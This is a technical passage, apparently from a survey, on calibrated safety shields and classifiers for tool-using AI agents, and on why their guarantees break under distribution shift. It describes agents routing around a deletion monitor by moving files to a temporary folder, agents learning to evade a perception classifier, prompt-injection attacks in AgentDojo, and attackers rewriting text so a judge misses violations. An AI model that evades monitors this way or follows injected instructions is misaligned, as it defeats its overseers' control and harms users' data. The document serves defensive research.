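Stopping at the strictest threshold prevented most unsafe outcomes, but also most task completions. Warnings offered a better compromise, but they change the agent's behaviour, so the chain learned from unmonitored runs no longer describes the agent exactly.

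In the driving tests, which used the Apollo driving software instead of a language model, ProbGuard warned of every violation in advance. At θ = 0.3 it raised no false alarms, and its warnings came 0.01 to 15.84 seconds before the violations. The longest warning time, 38.66 seconds, came at θ = 0.7, but at that setting ProbGuard also raised an alarm in every safe scenario, so its alarms did not distinguish safe scenarios from unsafe ones.

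Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not cover cases where the abstraction is inadequate. Their driving states also come from Apollo's perception software, so a misread traffic light would put a wrong state into the model.

### Combining the two errors

Baheri and Wei's theorem requires the agent to respect the shield, so it does not cover an agent whose shield reads wrong labels. A wrong label may lead the shield to permit an action that it would forbid in the true state. Adding the chance of a wrong label to the certified risk still gives a valid bound, as it did for shields with a known model. This bound is not in their paper, but it follows from their theorem by comparing the real agent with an imaginary one.

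The imaginary agent behaves exactly like the real one until the classifier gives its first wrong label, and then it halts before taking another action. Nobody could build this agent, because it would need to know the true labels. The theorem still applies to it, because the theorem covers every rule that depends only on the transcript so far, and the abstraction function computes the true labels from that transcript.

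Until the imaginary agent halts, all its labels are correct, so the shield permits each of its actions in the true state. Halting is always permitted. The theorem therefore limits its risk to V_T. The real agent's run is identical unless a label is wrong, which gives

P(real run is unsafe) ≤ V_T + P(at least one wrong label in T steps)

If the abstraction is only nearly Markov, the surcharge Tη/2 comes on top.

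The second term can be smaller, because it only has to include errors that let a forbidden action through. The argument still works if the imaginary agent instead waits until the shield is about to run an action that the shield would forbid with the true labels.

If the model bound holds with confidence 1 − δ₁ over the logs and the labelling bound holds with confidence 1 − δ₂ over the calibration data, both hold together with confidence at least 1 − δ₁ − δ₂. This is another union bound, so the two datasets may overlap.

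Suppose the model risk for a 50-step task is at most 1% with 97.5% confidence. It takes 368 recorded tasks with no harmful labelling error to show, with the same confidence, that at most 1% of tasks contain one. The total risk is then at most 2% with 95% confidence. If η is 0.0004, the added term for η raises this limit to 3%.

A marginal labelling guarantee gives a weaker result, because it holds only on average over calibration sets. The combined claim then has to be an average as well, and the chance that the model bound fails becomes part of the risk:

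average risk ≤ ε + δ₁ + e

where ε is the permitted model risk and *e* is the average chance of a harmful labelling error. With 1% for each of these and δ₁ = 5%, the limit is 7%. Collecting enough data for a smaller δ₁ would help more here than improving the classifier.

Bensalem and colleagues similarly add the failure probabilities of three layers of checks, which cover the agent's plan, its situation and its physical execution. If each layer works with probability 99%, the whole system is safe with probability at least 97%, whether or not the failures are independent. With a learned labeller, only the model term holds for every agent, because the chance of a wrong label depends on what the agent writes and does.

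### Why the logs need true labels

The theorem concerns transitions between true abstract states, so the logs used to estimate those transitions must record the true states. Labeling the logs with the classifier would take much less work, but its mistakes would become part of the model.

Suppose that a clean-up script deletes an unapproved file 2% of the time, and that the classifier misses half of these deletions. The script then appears to do harm only 1% of the time in the logs that the classifier labels. As the logs grow, the estimated risk of at least one unapproved deletion in ten uses approaches 9.6%, while the true risk is 18.3%.

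In this example, adding the chance of a wrong label would restore a valid bound. This does not work in general, because the classifier's labels may not satisfy the theorem's assumptions even if the true labels do. After a false "confirm", the tracked state "cleared" covers both users who approved and users who did not. The two groups may react differently later, in which case the next label depends on more than the current one. The probabilities may also differ between agents, because another agent may phrase its commands differently and cause different errors.

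Human labels can contain mistakes too. If 1% of the recorded next states in each row are wrong, the observed frequencies can be off by a distance of 0.02. Enlarging the confidence sets to allow for this can add as much as one percentage point of risk per step, or 50 points over a 50-step task. Ordinary code should therefore compute as many of the predicates as possible, so that people label only those that need interpretation.

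Labeling could still take substantial work. The file-system experiment used 4,000 runs of about four calls each, or roughly 17,000 calls. Code could label them all because the environment was a simulation.

Including the classifier's error rates in the model can give a tighter bound. Cleaveland and colleagues do this for automatic braking, and *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* does it for a shield. In both cases the engineer already knows how the vehicle or robot moves and needs to estimate only the perception errors.

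The shield version needs a confidence interval for every combination of true state and classifier output. With 15 states and 15 outputs, that makes 225 intervals, and each must hold with about 99.98% confidence to give 95% confidence overall. A tool-using agent would also need confidence sets for the environment's responses. Its logs would have to contain both the true label and the classifier's label at every step.

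## When the deployed agent differs from the calibration data

The proof behind a classical shield holds for every agent because it does not depend on which actions the agent proposes. A bound on a classifier's miss rate, however, applies to a particular distribution of actions, which the agent produces. If the agent's behaviour changes, the bound may no longer apply, even if the policy, the shield and the classifier stay the same.

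### How a 1% miss rate becomes 100%

Suppose the file agent's classifier misses exactly 1% of deletions. It recognises delete commands and calls to delete_file every time. But in one deletion out of a hundred, the agent moved the files to a temporary folder that the computer empties at night, and the classifier labels all of these moves "other". The overall miss rate is a weighted average:

β = Σ w_f · β_f, over all forms f

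Here β_f is the miss rate for deletions of form *f*, and w_f is the share of deletions that take that form. The classifier determines the β_f, which are all 0 or 1 in this example, but the agent determines the shares.

In calibration, the classifier missed ten of the old agent's 1,000 deletions, which gives a Clopper-Pearson upper bound of about 1.7% on the miss rate. The classifier misses deletions that use the temporary folder, so if a new version of the agent uses that folder for 20% of its deletions, the miss rate is 20%. In ten attempts to delete something without approval, the chance that at least one gets through then rises from 10% to 89%. If the agent always uses the temporary folder, the classifier misses every deletion. The 1.7% bound is still correct for the old agent.

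Class-conditional calibration protects against a change in how often the agent deletes things, but not against a change in how it deletes them, because it averages over all deletions in the calibration set.

An engineer could go further and calibrate each form separately. If the miss rate is at most 5% for each of ten forms, it is at most 5% for any mixture of them, because a weighted average cannot exceed the largest value being averaged. But this does not cover a form that nobody has recorded. The same problem can recur within a form, for example if the classifier classifies shell scripts more accurately than Python scripts.

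A guarantee for every agent would have to hold for every possible input. A deterministic classifier's worst-case miss rate is 0 if it catches every violation an agent could write, and 1 otherwise, because an agent could keep writing a violation that the classifier misses. Testing cannot show that the rate is 0 when the number of possible commands is practically unlimited. That requires a proof about all inputs, which is feasible if ordinary code reads the label from structured fields, or if the shield accepts only a short list of command forms and blocks everything else. Such a proof is much harder for a neural network that reads free text.

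A weaker guarantee is possible if something limits how far the new agent can depart from the old one. If no form of deletion is more than *B* times as common with the new agent as with the old one, each term in the average grows by a factor of at most *B*, so

β_new ≤ B · β_old

With *B* = 5, a miss rate of 1% on the calibration data becomes at most 5% in deployment. For the agent that always uses the temporary folder, *B* is 100, so the bound is 100% and therefore useless.

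### Blocking changes what the agent proposes

Installing the shield is enough to change the agent's behaviour. After a block, the agent reads the refusal and proposes something else, and logs of the unshielded agent contain no such proposals.

Ray proves that this gap can matter, using two systems with two steps each. In both, the judge gives every action the same score, and the first proposal is a violation with probability *q*. If the shield permits it, the second proposal is harmless in both systems. The two systems therefore have identical unshielded logs and identical ROC curves for the judge. If the shield blocks the first proposal, the second is still harmless in system A but is a violation with probability *p* in system B.

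An operator who wants zero risk has to block the first proposal in both systems, because the scores contain no information. The shield can then permit the second proposal in A but has to block it in B. The expected number of harmless actions blocked is 1 − *q* in A and (1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*) in B, or 0.9 and 1.6 if *q* is 10% and *p* is 30%. Unshielded runs and judge scores alone are therefore not enough to calculate how many harmless actions a shield must block to eliminate risk. They are not enough to calculate a shield's risk either, since a shield that blocks only the first proposal has zero risk in A and a 30% risk in B.

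A second example from Ray shows how large the error can be. The judge gives 40% of first proposals a high score, and 80% of these are violations. The other 60% get a low score, and 20% of those are violations. Permitting a proposal ends the task. If the first proposal is blocked, the agent makes a second one, which always gets the low score. The second proposal is a violation 60% of the time if the blocked proposal had a high score, and 2% if it had a low one.

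A shield that blocks high-scoring proposals and permits low-scoring ones lets a violation through in 36% of tasks. Of those 36 percentage points, 12 come from first proposals and 24 from second attempts after a block. An engineer who tested this shield only on first proposals would estimate the risk at 12%.

In this example, a shield that remembers what it has blocked has to block an average of 0.55 harmless proposals per task to keep the risk within 5%. A shield that considers only the current score and the step number has to block 0.86, and one with a single fixed threshold has to block 1.14.

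### Attacks with and without a shield

Ray also measured the effect of blocking in live runs of AgentDojo. The agent, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, worked on tasks in four settings while hidden instructions tried to redirect it. A separate judge scored each proposed tool call, and the shield blocked calls whose score reached a threshold:

| Judge | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
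|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 of 949 | 25.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12% | 30 of 949 | 24.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 78% | 4 of 949 | 18.0% |

The shield with the 3-billion-parameter judge prevented most attacks, but it did so by blocking nearly four in five calls. In the workspace setting, where no attack succeeded even without a shield, it blocked 85% of calls and cut the share of completed tasks from 26.4% to 16.3%. The reduction with the 7-billion-parameter judge could be due to chance.

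Results on fixed text did not predict which judge would help. Gemma-2-9B had ranked the AgentDojo strings about as well as any judge, but at three thresholds it did not significantly reduce successful attacks in either setting where Ray tried it. At the strictest threshold in the banking setting, it blocked 35% of calls, but successful attacks fell only from 12 to 9 in 144 runs.

Ray separately reran the 389 tasks from the three settings where attacks could succeed and compared each task with and without the shield. With the 3-billion-parameter judge, 34 attacks succeeded only without the shield and five succeeded only with it. Those five were more than half of the nine attacks that succeeded with the shield. With the 7-billion-parameter judge, 29 attacks succeeded only without the shield and 22 only with it.

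Ray takes the new attacks as proof that a block can divert the agent into a different attack. That is plausible, but some of the new attacks may come from variation between runs. Without any shield, 45 attacks succeeded on these 389 tasks in the main experiment and 38 in the rerun. Running the unshielded agent twice on each task and counting the disagreements would show how many of the new attacks come from this variation.

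A block can also change the kind of violation the agent attempts, which breaks the exchangeability Ray's per-step bound requires. Suppose the file agent responds to every blocked deletion by moving the files to the temporary folder. The classifier still catches 99% of first attempts, but all the files disappear anyway.

### Training, updates and new tools

Training an agent with the shield in place can make the shift much larger. Suppose an operator rewards the file agent for freeing disk space and fine-tunes it on its successful runs. The shield stopped every unapproved deletion that the classifier recognised, so the only ones left in those runs used the temporary folder. Such deletions were 1% of the unapproved deletions the agent proposed, but they are 100% of those in its training data. The agent can learn to favour the temporary folder without any aim of evading the shield. Similarly,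 in the Toronto group's traffic-light task, agents learned to reverse through the intersection because the classifier could not detect the light from there.

The bound that Baheri and Wei prove still holds after the agent's model is replaced if the environment, interface, permissions and abstraction stay the same, but the bound on labelling errors may not. Baheri and Wei expect operators to replace their models every few months. Each replacement would then require about 60,000 new labelled actions to show a 1% miss rate, if 0.5% of actions are violations.

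A new tool can invalidate both bounds. If the file agent gets a tool that synchronises folders, a single call may delete files on a server. The calibration set contains no such calls, and the model of the environment does not list their outcomes. A new tool is at least easy to detect, since ordinary code can block every tool absent from the calibration data.

### Recalibrating on the shielded system

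The obvious remedy is to collect calibration data from the shielded agent. Scarbro and colleagues propose doing this in a loop for their taxiing robot, though they did not test it. An engineer would calibrate the classifier on the initial images, run the shielded robot in simulation to collect new ones, recalibrate on those, and repeat.

Recalibration changes the shield, and the new shield changes the data again. According to *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026), a conformal threshold for a robot controller is valid only for the policy that produced the calibration data, and the next policy needs an extra margin.

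*Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) uses the term "endogenous distribution shift" for a shift that the system itself causes. In the paper's simulations, an agent predicts where others will move and keeps a distance that allows for errors in its predictions. The others react to that distance, which changes the errors. The agent then recalibrates, and the cycle repeats.

The loop provably settles down if the product of two sensitivities is below 1: how much the calibrated distance changes when the others' movements change, and how much their movements change when the distance changes. If the product is 0.5, each round at least halves the gap to the stable state, so at most about 3% of the original gap is left after five rounds. The safety guarantee applies to the stable state, not to the rounds before it. In the simulations, the method improved success rates by up to 9.6% over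 other conformal methods.

An engineer has to stop the loop at some point, usually before it reaches equilibrium. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) estimates how much coverage is lost by stopping early ("performative" describes predictions that change what they predict). If the data change with sensitivity *L* and the loop stops at distance ε from equilibrium, coverage falls short by an amount on the order of *L*ε, on top of the usual sampling error. *Performative Risk Control* (2025) looks for the least cautious threshold that keeps risk within a limit when deployment changes the data.

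Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, obtain a guarantee for every round. In their main example, a car plans a path near a pedestrian who moves away from it. After each round of 1,000 simulated drives, they compute the radius *q_j* around the pedestrian's predicted path that contains the real path at least 90% of the time, with 95% confidence. The radius for the next round is

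r_{j+1} = q_j + M_{j+1}

where M_{j+1} is the furthest that the planned change in the car's driving could move the pedestrian. The margin depends on the new driving plan and the plan depends on the radius, so the method has to solve for both together.

With the margin, coverage stayed at the 90% target while the radius shrank from a cautious starting value to about 0.78. Without the margin, coverage dropped to near zero in the early rounds and recovered only once the radius had stabilised. Calibrating only once also led to coverage near zero. A second study used quadcopters that had all learned to avoid each other, so the shift was small. In that study, coverage did not collapse when recalibrating without a margin.

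The method needs a safe starting policy, and its 95% confidence applies to each round separately. Over 20 rounds, the permitted 5% chances of failure add up to 100%, so the method provides no guarantee for all the rounds together unless the engineer sets a stricter level for each. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues prove that the radius converges when the feedback gain, which measures how strongly a change in the radius affects the pedestrian's movements, is below one third. With the quadcopters, the gain was 0.6, so the theorem does not apply, although the radius still settled.

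The margin relies on physical continuity. A small change in a car's speed can change a pedestrian's position by only a limited amount. A language model has no comparable limit and may switch from issuing a delete command to using the temporary folder after a single refusal. The classifier's score can then fall from nearly 1 to nearly 0 even though the shield has barely changed.

An engineer can avoid the loop by freezing the agent, the classifier and the threshold, then testing that exact combination in a sandbox. The test runs include the agent's reactions to being blocked. If 299 independent tasks contain no violation, the combination breaks the policy in at most 1% of such tasks, with 95% confidence. Changing the agent or the threshold afterwards requires a new test on new tasks.

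### Reweighting old data

Weighted conformal prediction is a method for reusing the old calibration data. It weights each example by the probability of its action under the new agent divided by the probability under the old one, so actions that the new agent is more likely to take than the old one count for more.

If ten of the old agent's 1,000 deletions used the temporary folder, and a new agent uses it 20% of the time, each of those ten examples gets a weight of 20 and each of the others about 0.81. The weighted miss rate is 200/(200 + 800), or 20%, which is correct, but this estimate relies almost entirely on ten examples. In a sample of 20 deletions by the old agent, there is an 82% chance that none used the temporary folder, and then no weighting can reveal the misses.

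Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, use the weights to decide how far a new agent may depart from an old one. They start from a policy π₀ whose risk is known to be at most α. Given a new policy π, they construct a mixture of the two:

π_β(a) ∝ min( π(a), β · π₀(a) )

A small β gives roughly the old policy and a large β gives the new one. The algorithm tries values of β in increasing order, starting with the most cautious. For each value, it estimates the risk from the weighted data, adding the worst possible loss for the new case. It stops before the estimate exceeds α.

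The mixture can make an action more than β times as likely as the old agent does, because the probabilities still have to be rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose the new agent uses the temporary folder for 99.9% of its deletions and the old agent uses it for 1%. With β = 1, the mixture still uses it for 91%. Bringing that back to 1% requires a β of about 0.001. Nobody could guess a safe value, so the calibration step is essential.

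The resulting guarantee is

E[loss] ≤ α + max(α, B − α) · ε

where *B* is the highest possible loss and ε measures how much the chosen β changes, in relative terms, when one calibration example is replaced by another. With α = 5%, B = 1 and ε = 2%, the bound is 6.9%. In one test, a small language model proposed sequences in a synthetic version of a protein-design problem. Without the method, over 80% of its proposals came to break the constraints, while the method kept the rate at the chosen level.

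Prinster and colleagues require the operator to compute the probability of each action under both the old and the new agent, which an operator of a hosted model often cannot do. They also assume that the situations in which the agent acts keep the same distribution. This assumption fails in a task with many steps, because each action changes the transcript on which the next one depends. Treating the whole task as one action avoids this problem, but then the ratios of new to old probability multiply across the steps. If each of 50 steps is 10% more likely under the new agent, the whole task is about 117 times as likely, and a few tasks in the calibration data can end up with nearly all the weight.

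The weights are also hard to compute when an agent has been updated several times. Each policy depends on data that earlier policies collected, so the exact weights require summing over every order in which the observations could have occurred. For 20 observations, there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders. Prinster and colleagues therefore use an approximation that treats all past policies as one mixture. Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026) point out in *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* that the guarantee holds only for the exact weights.

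Guo and colleagues propose a different approximation. They make a table of the probability that each policy gives to each observed action, rescale its rows and columns in turn until each sums to 1, and use the last row as the weights. They also aim for a guarantee about the chosen policy instead of an average over calibration sets. To get it, they estimate the largest error in the risk estimates across all candidate settings, add this margin to each setting's estimated risk, and allow only the settings that stay within the limit.

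This second guarantee is asymptotic. In the limit of infinitely many rounds, the probability that the chosen policy exceeds the permitted risk is at most δ, but the theorem gives no bound for any finite number of rounds. An operator can therefore choose between a guarantee that holds on average but requires weights that are impractical to compute, and one that holds with high confidence only in the limit of unlimited data.

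### Adjusting the threshold during use

Adaptive conformal inference makes no attempt to model the shift. It changes the permitted error rate after each step, depending on whether the last prediction set contained the true label:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

Here err_t is 1 after an error and 0 otherwise, α is the target and γ sets the size of the adjustments. An error lowers α_t, which makes the next sets larger, and each success raises it slightly. Adding up the updates over *T* steps gives

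average error − α = (α₁ − α_{T+1}) / (γT)

Once α_t reaches zero, the sets contain every label and no error is possible, so α_t never falls below −γ. The average error can therefore exceed the target only by an amount that shrinks as *T* grows. Unlike the bounds on labelling errors from a fixed calibration set, this guarantee holds for every agent.

However, the guarantee covers only the long-run average error. With a target of 5%, γ = 0.01 and α₁ = 5%, the average error over 1,000 steps is at most 5.6%. The shield could therefore go 945 steps without an error, becoming more and more lenient, and then make 55 errors in a row. The file agent could produce this pattern by doing routine work for weeks and then starting a clean-up.

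Newer versions have the same limitation. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that AdaptNC, which adjusts the scores as well as the threshold, also guarantees only long-run average coverage. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues consider averages over time undesirable for safe planning. The objection is stronger for irreversible actions, such as deleting a folder, because a good average does not undo them.

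The method also needs the true label after every step, including steps the shield blocked. If the operator learns of a missed deletion only when a user complains, every unnoticed miss counts as a success and makes the shield more lenient. With reliable labels, a falling α_t is at least a useful warning that the classifier is making more errors than expected. Prinster and colleagues similarly recommend monitoring for shifts so operators know when to recalibrate.

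### Deliberate manipulation

An attacker can look for the inputs on which the classifier fails. Ray models an attacker who knows the judge and its threshold and can change the text that the judge reads, up to a budget ρ, such as a maximum number of inserted tokens. The action itself, its effect and its true label stay the same. Let η̄ be the largest increase in the miss rate that such changes can cause at any threshold. If the shield was calibrated on violations without an attacker, for a permitted risk of δ over *H* steps, then

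average risk ≤ min(1, δ + H · η̄)

because each step's miss rate can rise by at most η̄ and the union bound adds up the steps. For a 50-step task with δ = 1%, an η̄ of 0.1% raises the bound to 6%, and an η̄ of 2% makes it useless.

The risk can grow with *H* even when it is calculated exactly rather than with the union bound. Ray describes a case in which every step is a violation, the steps are independent and the attacker always raises the miss rate β by the full η. The risk is then 1 − (1 − β − η)^H. With a miss rate of 5% and ten steps, the risk is 40% without the attacker and 94% if the attacker adds 20 percentage points to the miss rate.

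If the engineer has verified a value of η̄ below δ/*H*, stricter calibration restores the guarantee. Ray proves that setting the per-step target to δ/*H* − η̄ keeps the average risk within δ against every attacker with that budget. For the 50-step task, δ/*H* is 0.02%. If η̄ is 0.01%, the new target is 0.01%, so the minimum number of calibration violations rises from 4,999 to 9,999. The shield also has to block more harmless actions.

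Verifying η̄ is the hard part because it requires an upper limit that holds for every change within the budget. Testing attacks gives only a lower limit, since an untested attack may work better. In Ray's experiment, rewritten text raised the miss rate by 0.20 to 0.60 for 8 of 11 judges. Even an increase of 0.20 is 1,000 times the whole per-step allowance for the 50-step task. Ray tested only one threshold and does not conclude that calibration would fail at every threshold.

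A shield designed to catch every manipulated violation may have to block nearly everything, because it can permit only actions whose scores no manipulated violation can receive. If manipulated violations can receive the same scores as 90% of harmless actions, the shield has to block at least that 90%. Changing the threshold doesn't help, because the judge's score no longer distinguishes those harmless actions from manipulated violations.

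The theorem does not apply to attackers who change the action as well as the text around it. An attacker who persuades the file agent to use the temporary folder has changed the command that runs, so η̄ does not cover the resulting misses. Checks on structured fields are less exposed to rewriting, since code that adds up payment amounts gets the same total however persuasive the surrounding text is.
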